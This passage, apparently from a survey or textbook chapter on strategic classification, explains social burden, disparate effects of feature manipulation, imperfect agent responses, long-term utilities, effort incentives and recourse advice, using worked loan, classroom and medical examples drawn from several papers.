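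This is probably because CSERM uses every feature, whichever group it is in. A feature's group only determines whether the algorithm predicts a mover's outcome from its old or new value. For people who don't move, putting a feature in the wrong group has no direct effect on the outcome the algorithm assumes, and the feature still helps it predict.

A causal classifier doesn't have this tolerance, because it discards every feature the institution believes is spurious. If the institution mistakes a cause for a spurious feature, it loses that feature's information, as in the version of the test that did so much damage. If it mistakes a spurious feature for a cause, it keeps the information but doesn't realize that people can game the classifier.

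In the earlier linear model, where Y = X_c + U, a bank that wrongly keeps X_s does worse than the correct causal predictor only once everyone raises X_s by more than about 1.41. A bank that correctly discards X_s but wrongly discards X_c too has to predict the same value for everyone, which raises its mean squared error from 1 to 2. Keeping both features is worse than discarding both only once everyone raises X_s by more than about 2.45. A bank that is unsure about both features therefore has a lower error if it keeps them, unless its applicants can raise X_s by a large amount.

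## What a gaming-resistant rule costs the people it judges

A bank that expects applicants to adapt usually asks more of them than a bank that doesn't. The higher threshold keeps out bad borrowers who would otherwise climb to it, but good borrowers who start below it have to climb too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this expense the social burden of a classifier f:

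$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big].$$

The measure takes the cost of the cheapest change that would get each person accepted and averages it over people with a positive outcome. The cost is zero for anyone the bank already accepts. The average includes people who won't attempt the change because it would cost them more than the loan is worth. Outcomes are fixed in this model, so a good borrower who makes the change only shows the bank that they were already a good borrower.

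### Stricter thresholds

The earlier population, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, shows how the burden grows. Applicants who start at 5 or above are good borrowers. Each extra point takes one unit of effort and a loan is worth two units, so nobody raises their score by more than 2 points.

| Threshold | Bank's error rate | Social burden | Mean payoff, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
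| 5 | 20% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The mean payoff is the value of the loans minus the effort, averaged over good and bad borrowers. Applicants exert the same total effort at all three thresholds, but at 5 it comes only from bad borrowers and at 7 only from good ones. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 removes as many errors as raising it from 5 to 6 but adds three times as much burden. A bank that cares even moderately about its good applicants might therefore stop at 6.

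Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general when raising one's apparent probability of repaying takes effort or money, larger rises take more, and lowering it takes none. Every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on that probability. If nobody adapted, the best threshold would be 50%. With adaptation, accuracy peaks at a threshold τ\* of 50% or more, while the social burden never falls as the threshold rises. Any rule more accurate than the 50% threshold therefore also has a higher burden.

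A bank has more choice if it only needs a stable rule, meaning one that is optimal for the data it produces. In the example, every threshold from 6 to 7 is stable because at least half of the people who climb to it are good borrowers. Milli and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the stable thresholds form a range with τ\* at the top, so the bank can pick one with a lower burden.

### Who pays more

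The social gap is the difference in social burden between two groups. Milli and colleagues prove that it widens as the threshold rises in two situations. In the first, good borrowers in one group start with lower scores. Suppose those in group A are spread evenly between 5 and 10, and those in group B between 5 and 7. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 raises group A's burden from 0.1 to 0.4 and group B's from 0.25 to 1, so the gap widens from 0.15 to 0.6. In the second, both groups have the same scores but group B finds it harder to change them. If each point takes group B twice as much effort, its burden is always twice group A's, so the gap equals group A's burden and grows with it.

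The first situation occurs in American credit data. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per point and found that the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the threshold rose, at every cost they tried. They didn't measure the actual cost of raising a score, so the data show which group would bear the larger burden but not how much larger it would be.

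A common fairness test checks whether a classifier accepts the same share of good borrowers from each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that a classifier can pass this test and still leave a large gap in burden. For example, a bank might refuse half the good borrowers in each of two groups, with the refused borrowers 1 point short in one group and 4 points short in the other. The burdens are then 0.5 and 2.

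Who gets the wrong decision also depends on how easily each person can change their features. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study an institution that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. Suppose half of the applicants can gain up to 3 points and the other half only 1. A threshold of 8 would be perfect for the first group and a threshold of 6 for the second. At 7, the bank accepts members of the first group who started between 4 and 5, all bad borrowers, and refuses members of the second who started between 5 and 6, all good borrowers.

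Hu and colleagues prove that every threshold worth considering produces false positives only in the low-cost group and false negatives only in the high-cost group. In the example, the bank's overall error rate is 10% at every threshold from 6 to 8, so the bank can't use accuracy to choose among them, although the choice matters a great deal to the applicants.

Paying part of the high-cost group's expenses is an obvious remedy that can harm the group it is meant to help and benefit only the institution. In one of the paper's examples, features run from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 1. Without a subsidy, the institution's best threshold is about 0.398, and it makes no errors in the high-cost group. With a subsidy, its best choice is to pay 44% of that group's costs and raise the threshold to about 0.546. A member of the group who starts at 0.35 then spends 0.99 to get accepted, even after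 the subsidy, compared with 0.47 before. For some qualified members, reaching the threshold now costs more than acceptance is worth. The low-cost group faces the same higher threshold with no subsidy.

The theorem proves only that such cases exist. The harm comes from the higher threshold, and Hu and colleagues note that an institution can avoid the harm by keeping the classifier it used before the subsidy.

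### People who respond imperfectly

These results assume that agents know the rule and respond to it optimally. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that an institution which relies on this assumption imposes an unnecessarily high burden. They compare optimal responses with any other behaviour that meets two conditions: nobody goes to more trouble than acceptance is worth to them, and lowering the threshold never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Each agent has a single score, and the repayment rate rises with it. Under mild assumptions, the institution's best threshold for perfectly strategic agents is at least as high as its best threshold for any other population in this class, so the social burden is at least as high too.

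Overestimating how strategic applicants are can hurt both the bank and good borrowers. Perfectly strategic applicants adapt whenever it is worthwhile, so the bank has to guard against every bad borrower who would find the threshold worth reaching. But suppose only 40% of applicants in the first example adapt. A bank that expects all of them to adapt sets its threshold at 7 and wrongly refuses good borrowers who stay between 5 and 7, an error of 12%. With a threshold of 5, the error would be 8%, and no good borrower would have to adapt.

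Some evidence suggests that people respond imperfectly. If everyone responded optimally to a cutoff, scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that credit scores from 2003 show neither feature around 620, the score lenders commonly required for the best loans. But lenders also used other information and different cutoffs, which could blur the pattern. The Nairobi phone experiment is more direct evidence, because participants who saw the formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction but by widely varying amounts.

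The stable thresholds that gave the bank more choice can also disappear when people respond imperfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable threshold exists if some randomly chosen agents, however few, never adapt and the rest respond optimally. A bank that keeps retraining then swings between a lenient threshold and a strict one.

Their alternative model gives each agent a slightly wrong idea of where the threshold is. Stable thresholds exist again, and the best threshold has a strictly lower social burden when cost equals distance. In their simulations, the burden fell further as the agents' errors grew. But social burden counts only the minimum cost of qualifying. It leaves out the effort wasted by agents who misjudge the threshold and fall short, so the advantage for agents may be smaller than the measure suggests.

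### When adaptation changes the outcome

If raising one's income makes one a better borrower, a demanding rule does more than sort people, and one might expect agents to gain from it. Góis and colleagues show that in the short term they still lose. They compare an institution that fits the most accurate rule to past data, as if nobody would adapt, with one that chooses the most accurate rule after adaptation. According to their Lemma 6.6, the institution with foresight accepts only people whom the other would also have accepted, and it turns some of those away. The lemma assumes the following:

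- The family of classifiers is flexible enough to set the decision separately for each combination of features.
- The population has full support, which means that there are agents at every point from which someone could just afford to reach either rule's boundary.
- Both sides have short-term goals. The institution counts only its errors, and agents count only acceptance and effort.
- More of a causal feature, in its good direction, never makes the outcome worse, and the two rules differ. (The appendix adds these two conditions.)

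Of the four kinds of adaptation, improvement and reversed incentives don't affect accuracy, so foresight matters only because of gaming and wasted effort. An institution that foresees gaming can deter it by requiring more. Foreseeing wasted effort also lets it require more, since good agents whom it would otherwise wrongly refuse will adapt to meet the new boundary. Neither gives it a reason to require less, so the boundary moves up, beyond agents who could only just reach the old one. Full support ensures that such agents exist.

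It follows directly that the agents' mean short-term utility falls (Proposition 6.7), because fewer agents get the benefit of acceptance and those who still have to adapt need more effort to be accepted.

In the version of the loan example where 70% of applicants have family wealth, a bank without foresight sets its threshold at 30. Suppose the budget is 10, and 100 applicants earn 25 while another 100 earn 35. Those earning 25 spend 5 to get a loan worth 10, those earning 35 get one without effort, and 60 of the 200 default. A bank with foresight sets the threshold at 40. Applicants earning 35 now spend 5, those earning 25 can't reach 40 within the budget, and nobody defaults. The applicants' mean utility falls from 7.5 to 2.5.

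The second bank makes no errors, but only 100 people repay a loan, compared with 140 before. Under a more lenient rule, 70 of the applicants with an income of 25 would have raised it to 30 and repaid. Under the stricter rule they stay at 25 and would default if they got a loan, so refusing them counts as correct. The bank's accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the improvement they would have made.

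If only 30% had family wealth, both banks would choose 40, and foresight would not make the applicants worse off. This is why the lemma requires the two rules to differ.

Setting a causal rule's threshold at the safe end of the ambiguous region also changes who is misjudged when one group finds it harder to change than another. The false positives among people who can change easily disappear, and any errors that remain are false negatives among people who find it hard to change.

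### Utilities in the worked example

The earlier example of the error-free rule, the population with a hidden coin, also shows how large the loss is at δ = 0.5. The rule without foresight is the linear rule that makes the fewest errors on past data, and it uses X_s. The rule with foresight is the causal rule X_c ≥ 0.

| After adaptation | Without foresight | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 87% | 75% |
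| False positives, share of all agents | 16.2% | 0% |
| Positive outcomes | 71% | 75% |
| Mean effort | 0.0615 | 0.0625 |
| Mean utility, no false-positive loss | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Social burden, by original outcomes | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Góis and colleagues put the utility without foresight slightly higher, at 0.381 to 0.382. When they correct the mean effort for a small triangle that contains no agents, they subtract the triangle's area times the cost but don't multiply by the population density of 1/8. With that factor, utility is about 0.375. This figure, the corrected effort, the outcomes and the burdens are recalculated here and don't appear in the paper.

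Agents' mean utility falls by a sixth under the causal rule, almost entirely because the rule accepts about 12% fewer of all agents. Total effort barely changes, but much more of it comes from agents who would have had a positive outcome anyway, so the social burden is about seven times as high. Social burden includes only effort by agents who were positive at the start, so it leaves out effort by those who really improve.

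Lemma 6.6 doesn't strictly cover this example, because linear rules aren't flexible enough. About 0.2% of agents, all with a very low X_s, gain acceptance under the causal rule. A fully flexible institution without foresight could accept everyone with X_c ≥ 0, as well as anyone with both X_c ≥ −0.5 and X_s ≥ 1. A similar calculation gives a mean utility of about 0.354 under that rule, so switching to the causal one still hurts agents on average, though by less.

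In the worked example, the share of positive outcomes rises while the agents' utility falls. The same happened in Horowitz and Rosenfeld's card-fraud simulation, where mean welfare was −0.65 under the most accurate method and 0.25 under ordinary training.

Whether agents are worse off depends partly on what their utility includes. The worked example counts the full cost of raising one's income but only the loan as a benefit, although a higher income is presumably worth having for its own sake. The figures also leave out what agents lose later if they get a loan and default. Including those losses could reverse the comparison.

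## When the institution and the agents both gain

A borrower who defaults on a home loan can lose the house, and a student who gets into a course that is too hard may fail it. Both count as successes in short-term utility because they were accepted. When Góis and colleagues include these later losses, they find that a rule anticipating adaptation can be better for agents, on average, than one that ignores it.

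### Long-term utilities

For an agent who starts with features x, has hidden circumstances u and adapts to x′ = Δ_h(x), long-term utility is

$$r_p = h(x')\,\big[\delta - \delta_2\,(1-y(x',u))\big] - c(x,x').$$

The value of acceptance and the cost of adapting are the same as before. The new term is the false-positive loss δ₂, which agents suffer only if they get a positive decision and have a negative outcome. If a loan is worth 10 and a default later costs 8, an applicant who spends 4 to get the loan and then defaults ends up with −2.

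The institution's long-term utility is

$$r_i = -\mathbb{1}\{h \neq y\} - \epsilon\,\mathbb{1}\{h = y = 0\},$$

with h and y both measured after adaptation. Each error costs it 1 and each correct refusal costs it ε. A bank with ε above zero would rather find a good borrower than correctly turn away a bad one, since it earns nothing from the people it turns away.

If nobody could adapt, the institution and the agents would agree about people who would repay, because both gain from the loan. They would disagree about people who would default as long as δ₂ is below δ, because those people would still gain from the loan. Once δ₂ exceeds δ, the two sides would agree about them too, because they are better off without the loan.

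The comparison for agents who can adapt is again between h_pre, the rule of an institution without foresight, and h_post, the rule of an institution with foresight. Incentives are aligned if the agents' mean utility is at least as high under h_post as under h_pre. When δ₂ = 0 and the family of classifiers is flexible, incentives normally aren't aligned, because h_post is stricter.

### The break-even loss

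To find out how large δ₂ must be, Góis and colleagues keep ε at zero and sort the agents whose treatment changes into four groups. Δc is the extra effort an agent makes under h_post, which is negative for someone who stops adapting. The last column applies this to the earlier loan example, where 70% of applicants have family wealth, 100 applicants earn 25, 100 earn 35, and δ = 10. In that example, the threshold is 30 for h_pre and 40 for h_post.

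| Change from h_pre to h_post | Change in utility | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Still accepted, same outcome | −Δc | 70 people on 35, Δc = 5 |
| Default becomes repayment | δ₂ − Δc | 30 people on 35, Δc = 5 |
| Repayer loses the loan | −δ − Δc | 70 people on 25, Δc = −5 |
| Defaulter loses the loan | δ₂ − δ − Δc | 30 people on 25, Δc = −5 |

Adding up the four groups and asking when the total is positive gives Proposition 6.8:

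$$\delta_2 > \frac{c(\text{all}) + \delta\,\big[P(\text{TP}\to\text{N}) + P(\text{FP}\to\text{TN})\big]}{P(\text{impr}) + P(\text{FP}\to\text{TN})}.$$

Here c(all) is the average of Δc over the whole population, P(impr) is the share of agents whose default becomes repayment, and N stands for any refusal, right or wrong. The numerator is the agents' mean short-term loss from the stricter rule. The denominator is the fall in the share of false positives, which represents the later losses the rule prevents. If it prevents none, no value of δ₂ is high enough.

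In the loan example, half the applicants put in extra effort and the other half save the same amount, so c(all) is zero. The break-even loss is 10 × (0.35 + 0.15) / (0.15 + 0.15), or about 16.7. Applicants therefore prefer the stricter bank only if their loss from a default is considerably larger than the value of the loan.

The population with the hidden coin gives a lower figure. Integrating over that population at δ = 0.5 shows that the causal rule turns 10.1% of agents from false positives into true positives. It refuses another 6.1% who would have been false positives and 6.4% who would have been true positives. Mean effort rises by only 0.001, so the formula gives

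$$\frac{0.001 + 0.5\times(0.064+0.061)}{0.101+0.061} \approx 0.39.$$

The four groups leave out the 0.2% of agents who gain acceptance in this example, where the rules are linear. Including them lowers the figure from 0.393 to 0.386. Góis and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.43, which is a little high because they underestimate the effort under h_pre.

The break-even loss is lower than in the loan example because most of the would-be false positives stay accepted and improve with modest extra effort. It is also below 0.5, the value of acceptance, so agents can on average prefer the stricter rule even though acceptance followed by a negative outcome is still worth 0.114 to them before subtracting effort. Under h_pre, 9.4% of all agents put in more than 0.114 of effort to become false positives, so they would have done better not to adapt.

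### When the institution wants more good borrowers

A positive ε makes h_pre more lenient. At features where a share p of people repay, accepting someone has an expected cost of 1 − p and refusing them costs p + ε(1 − p). A bank without foresight therefore accepts when

$$p \ge \frac{1-\epsilon}{2-\epsilon}.$$

As ε rises from 0 to 0.5, the required repayment rate falls from one half to one third, and the bank lends to more people who will default. A bank with foresight can also reduce its correct refusals by giving people a reason to improve.

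If ε is large enough, though, a foresighted institution also becomes more lenient. Suppose the institution in the hidden-coin example uses only causal rules. A threshold of 0 correctly refuses 25% of agents, for a loss of 0.25ε. A threshold of −0.5 accepts everyone, and the 25% with a negative outcome cause a loss of 0.25. The institution therefore switches to the lower threshold once ε exceeds 1. This changes the agents' mean utility from 0.3125 to 0.4375 − 0.25δ₂, which is higher only if δ₂ is below 0.5.

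Góis and colleagues simulated a range of values of δ₂ and ε for agents with a budget of 0.3. When ε was small, h_post produced no false positives, so δ₂ had no effect on the agents' utility under that rule. But h_pre did produce false positives, and agents' utility under it fell as δ₂ rose. Alignment therefore required δ₂ to reach a minimum value, as the proposition predicts.

For ε between about 0.3 and 0.65, both rules produced more false positives. This leniency helped agents with a low δ₂ and hurt those with a high δ₂, who suffered more under h_pre than under h_post. At high ε the two rules were the same, presumably because the penalty for refusing people had become too large under either.

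The researchers repeated the simulation with the credit data, in which only the incomes and ages are real, and incentives again became aligned once δ₂ was large enough. Both simulations illustrate the accounting, but they do not measure how large δ₂ is for real borrowers or how people with a large δ₂ behave.

### Agents who ignore the later loss

That behaviour matters because agents in this model decide whether to adapt by comparing the cost with δ alone. δ₂ is included only when comparing the two rules. In the loan example, applicants on 25 without family wealth spend 5 to get a loan worth 10, even if the default that follows will cost them 17.

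Suppose instead that applicants know whether they have family wealth and think ahead. The bank's threshold is 30 and δ₂ is anything above 5. Applicants with an income of 25 and no family wealth now leave their income unchanged. Those with an income of 35 and no family wealth could borrow at once, but they first raise their income to 40, because 5 units of effort lowers their utility less than a default would. Nobody defaults, and mean utility is 6, compared with 2.5 under the threshold of 40. The bank makes no errors under either threshold.

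Lemma 6.6 supports a more general argument, because it shows that h_pre accepts everyone h_post accepts. If agents weigh δ₂ correctly and are free to turn down an offer, they can do under h_pre whatever they would have done under h_post, at the same cost, so they can't be worse off, however large δ₂ is. This holds even if agents don't know whether they will default, as long as they judge the probability correctly.

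So under the lemma's conditions, any long-term gain comes from preventing choices that agents would later regret. Many real borrowers may well underestimate how a default would affect them, and protecting them is a reasonable aim. But saying that the stricter rule protects people from regret is a weaker claim than saying that it gives them what they want. The result also suggests that a bank could help its applicants more by telling them how likely they are to default than by raising its threshold.

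### Who loses when the average rises

In the hidden-coin example, about 19% of agents are worse off under the causal rule however large δ₂ is. Two thirds of them would have had a positive outcome without adapting, and they now put in more effort to prove it. The others would have improved under the more lenient rule, which required only as much effort as they could manage. Under the causal rule they don't try, so they get neither acceptance nor the better outcome.

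All of these losing agents have U = 1, the favourable value of the hidden variable. At the break-even value of δ₂, agents with U = 1 lose about 0.072 on average, and agents with U = 0 gain the same amount. Some people might welcome this redistribution if U stands for family wealth, but a transfer in the other direction would also satisfy the definition of alignment.

The proposition also doesn't show that only causal rules can serve both sides. It compares two rules that are optimal for the institution, and h_post is causal only under further conditions, such as a budget above the max-gap. Góis and colleagues say explicitly that their theory doesn't exclude alignment with rules that also use spurious features.

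In the hidden-coin population at δ = 0.4, which is below the max-gap, the institution and the agents can both gain from using a spurious feature. Suppose the institution extends the causal rule X_c ≥ 0 to also accept agents who have both X_c ≥ −0.1 and X_s ≥ 1.2. As explained earlier, this lowers the error rate from 2.5% to about 1.4%, and agents with U = 0 have no incentive to fake the higher X_s. No agent is worse off, because agents can still qualify under the original rule. Mean utility rises from 0.24 to about 0.244, and this holds for every δ₂ because neither rule produces false positives.

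### Agents who want a correct prediction

A person whose false-positive loss exceeds the value of acceptance wants the loan only if they will repay it, so in effect they want the classifier to be right. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) studies users who want this from the start, such as people using a recommendation system. These users change their features to get a correct prediction, and the true label stays fixed.

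In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's models, each user has a noisy idea of their own label and adapts so that the prediction will match it. Suppose the best classifier is wrong about 20% of users when nobody adapts. If every user can reach either side of its boundary and 90% of them are right about their own label, adaptation reduces the error to 10%. By adapting, each user supplements the system's extensive data about other people with some private knowledge about themselves. Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that such a system should explain its model clearly, so that users can adapt effectively.

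They define a task as incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more errors after adaptation than the best classifier makes without it. This definition counts only errors, not the users' effort, which is reasonable when users mainly want accuracy but misleading for loans. In the hidden-coin example, the causal rule makes no errors after adaptation, whereas the best linear rule has an error rate of 7.7% before it. If we extended the definition to outcomes that change, this task would count as aligned even at δ₂ = 0, where the agents lose a sixth of their mean utility.

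### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

A teacher may care less about who passes a test than about whether students learned the material in order to pass. In Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, the evaluator can't see how agents spend their effort. It sees only features, such as test scores and homework marks, that effort raises. Each agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and feature i is

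$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big),$$

where x_j is the effort spent on action j, α_ji is how strongly that action contributes to the feature, and f_i is an increasing function with diminishing returns.

In their classroom example, studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose each hour of studying adds 1 point to each mark, and each hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points to the one mark it affects. If only the test counts, students cheat. If both marks count equally, they study, because an hour of studying adds 2 points in total and an hour of either shortcut adds only 1.5.

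If an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points, students can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of each, keep the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make them study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If agents can't get better features by shifting effort from the actions the evaluator wants to other actions, some linear rule induces the desired effort.

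A rule can encourage real improvement by combining features, even when people could game each one separately. That can't happen in the causal graph of Góis and colleagues with plain distance costs, because no action there raises income and education together. But Kleinberg and Raghavan don't ask whether agents gain. Their agents spend the whole budget under any rule and care only about the score, so their utility doesn't include the benefit of having learned something.

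### When agents know the rule only in part

All these results assume that agents know how their effort will affect the decision. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, agents may be unsure of this, and they look for the least effort that will pass with a chosen probability. In a special case with straight-line costs and unrelated uncertainties, the effort spent on feature f is proportional to

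$$\frac{\mu_f}{k_1 + k_2 v_f},$$

where μ_f is the expected total effect of the feature on the score, v_f is the variance of that effect, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. With both constants equal to 1, a feature with an expected effect of 1 and a variance of 3 gets less effort (0.25) than one with an expected effect of 0.8 and a variance of 1 (0.4).

The paper applies the model to the risk of cardiovascular disease, with eight features that patients can change. A doctor would prefer them to change the four lifestyle features (alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking). The rule takes only the other four as input (diabetes, blood lipids, blood pressure and obesity). Patients could change these directly, for example with medication.

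Patients who know the rule put most of their effort into lifestyle, even though the rule gives it no weight, because one lifestyle change improves several clinical measures. For a rule based on blood pressure alone, the combined effect of the lifestyle features has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 1.58, compared with 1 for the clinical measures. Measured the same way, lifestyle changes account for about 84% of the total effort. For a rule based on blood lipids, the share is about 78%.

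The share of patients who improve their diet falls as patients become less sure of the rule. A better diet affects all four clinical measures, so its effect on the score depends on four uncertain weights. Given the paper's effects, the variance of that effect is nearly three times the variance from treating a single measure directly, so treating one measure is safer for someone who mainly wants to pass.

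An institution that keeps its rule vague to prevent gaming may therefore discourage the changes it values most. The evidence for this comes from a calculation, not from observing patients. The calculation bases the strength of each causal link on how firmly experts agreed that the link is causal, not on the size of the effect, and it treats every feature as equally hard to change. All eight features cause the disease in the paper's graph, so using only causal features wouldn't make patients choose exercise over medication.

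### Advice to rejected applicants

An institution can reduce this uncertainty by offering recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they would have to change to be accepted. Recourse appears to help both sides, but Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, point out that it also reveals how the decision works, and that people can share this information and use it to manipulate their features. In their model, institutions that maximise their own utility often withhold recourse for this reason, which lowers the population's utility and harms sensitive groups most.

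For example, suppose advice would turn 60 rejected applicants into good borrowers, each worth 1 to the bank, but would also help other applicants fake their way into a loan, each costing the bank 5. If more than 12 people would fake, the bank does better by giving no advice, and the 60 lose their chance to become good borrowers.

Chen and colleagues find that subsidies for recourse lead institutions to offer it more often and can reduce both the social cost and the unfairness. In the earlier example from Hu and colleagues, a subsidy harmed its recipients, but outcomes there were fixed, so the money could only help people look better to the classifier. Paying for actions that make people better borrowers might avoid that harm, though the institution would still have to verify that people took those actions.

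Advice can also go out of date if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a recourse method as performatively valid if people who follow its advice and are accepted by the original model are also accepted by the model the institution trains afterwards. This must hold however much of the new data goes into the training set.

Advice to get a diploma can fail this test. In the earlier example of 100 applicants with an income of 35, half are graduates, 80% of the graduates repay, and 20% of the others do. Suppose the bank requires a 60% repayment rate and advises non-graduates to get a diploma, and they all do. If the training set gives the old and new populations equal weight, 60% of diploma holders repay and the bank still accepts them. Giving the new data more weight lowers the rate below 60%, and the bank starts to refuse people who followed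 its advice.

A performatively stable model always gives valid advice, because retraining doesn't change it. A model can also give valid advice without being stable, since retraining might only make it more lenient. A causal forecaster is stable under the conditions set out earlier, so advice to reach a certain income stays valid if those conditions hold. One condition is that the model can represent the repayment rate at each income. The bank that gave one forecast to everyone between 35 and 45 didn't meet it, and would have broken its promise to the people who raised their income to 35.

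Advice can be valid and still harm the person who follows it. A bank that lends to everyone earning 30, because 70% of them repay, can truthfully tell an applicant earning 25 that raising their income by 5 will get them a loan. The bank will still accept them after retraining, but if they have no family wealth, they will default and lose δ₂. With a threshold of 40, such advice would be harder to follow, but anyone who followed it could repay the loan.
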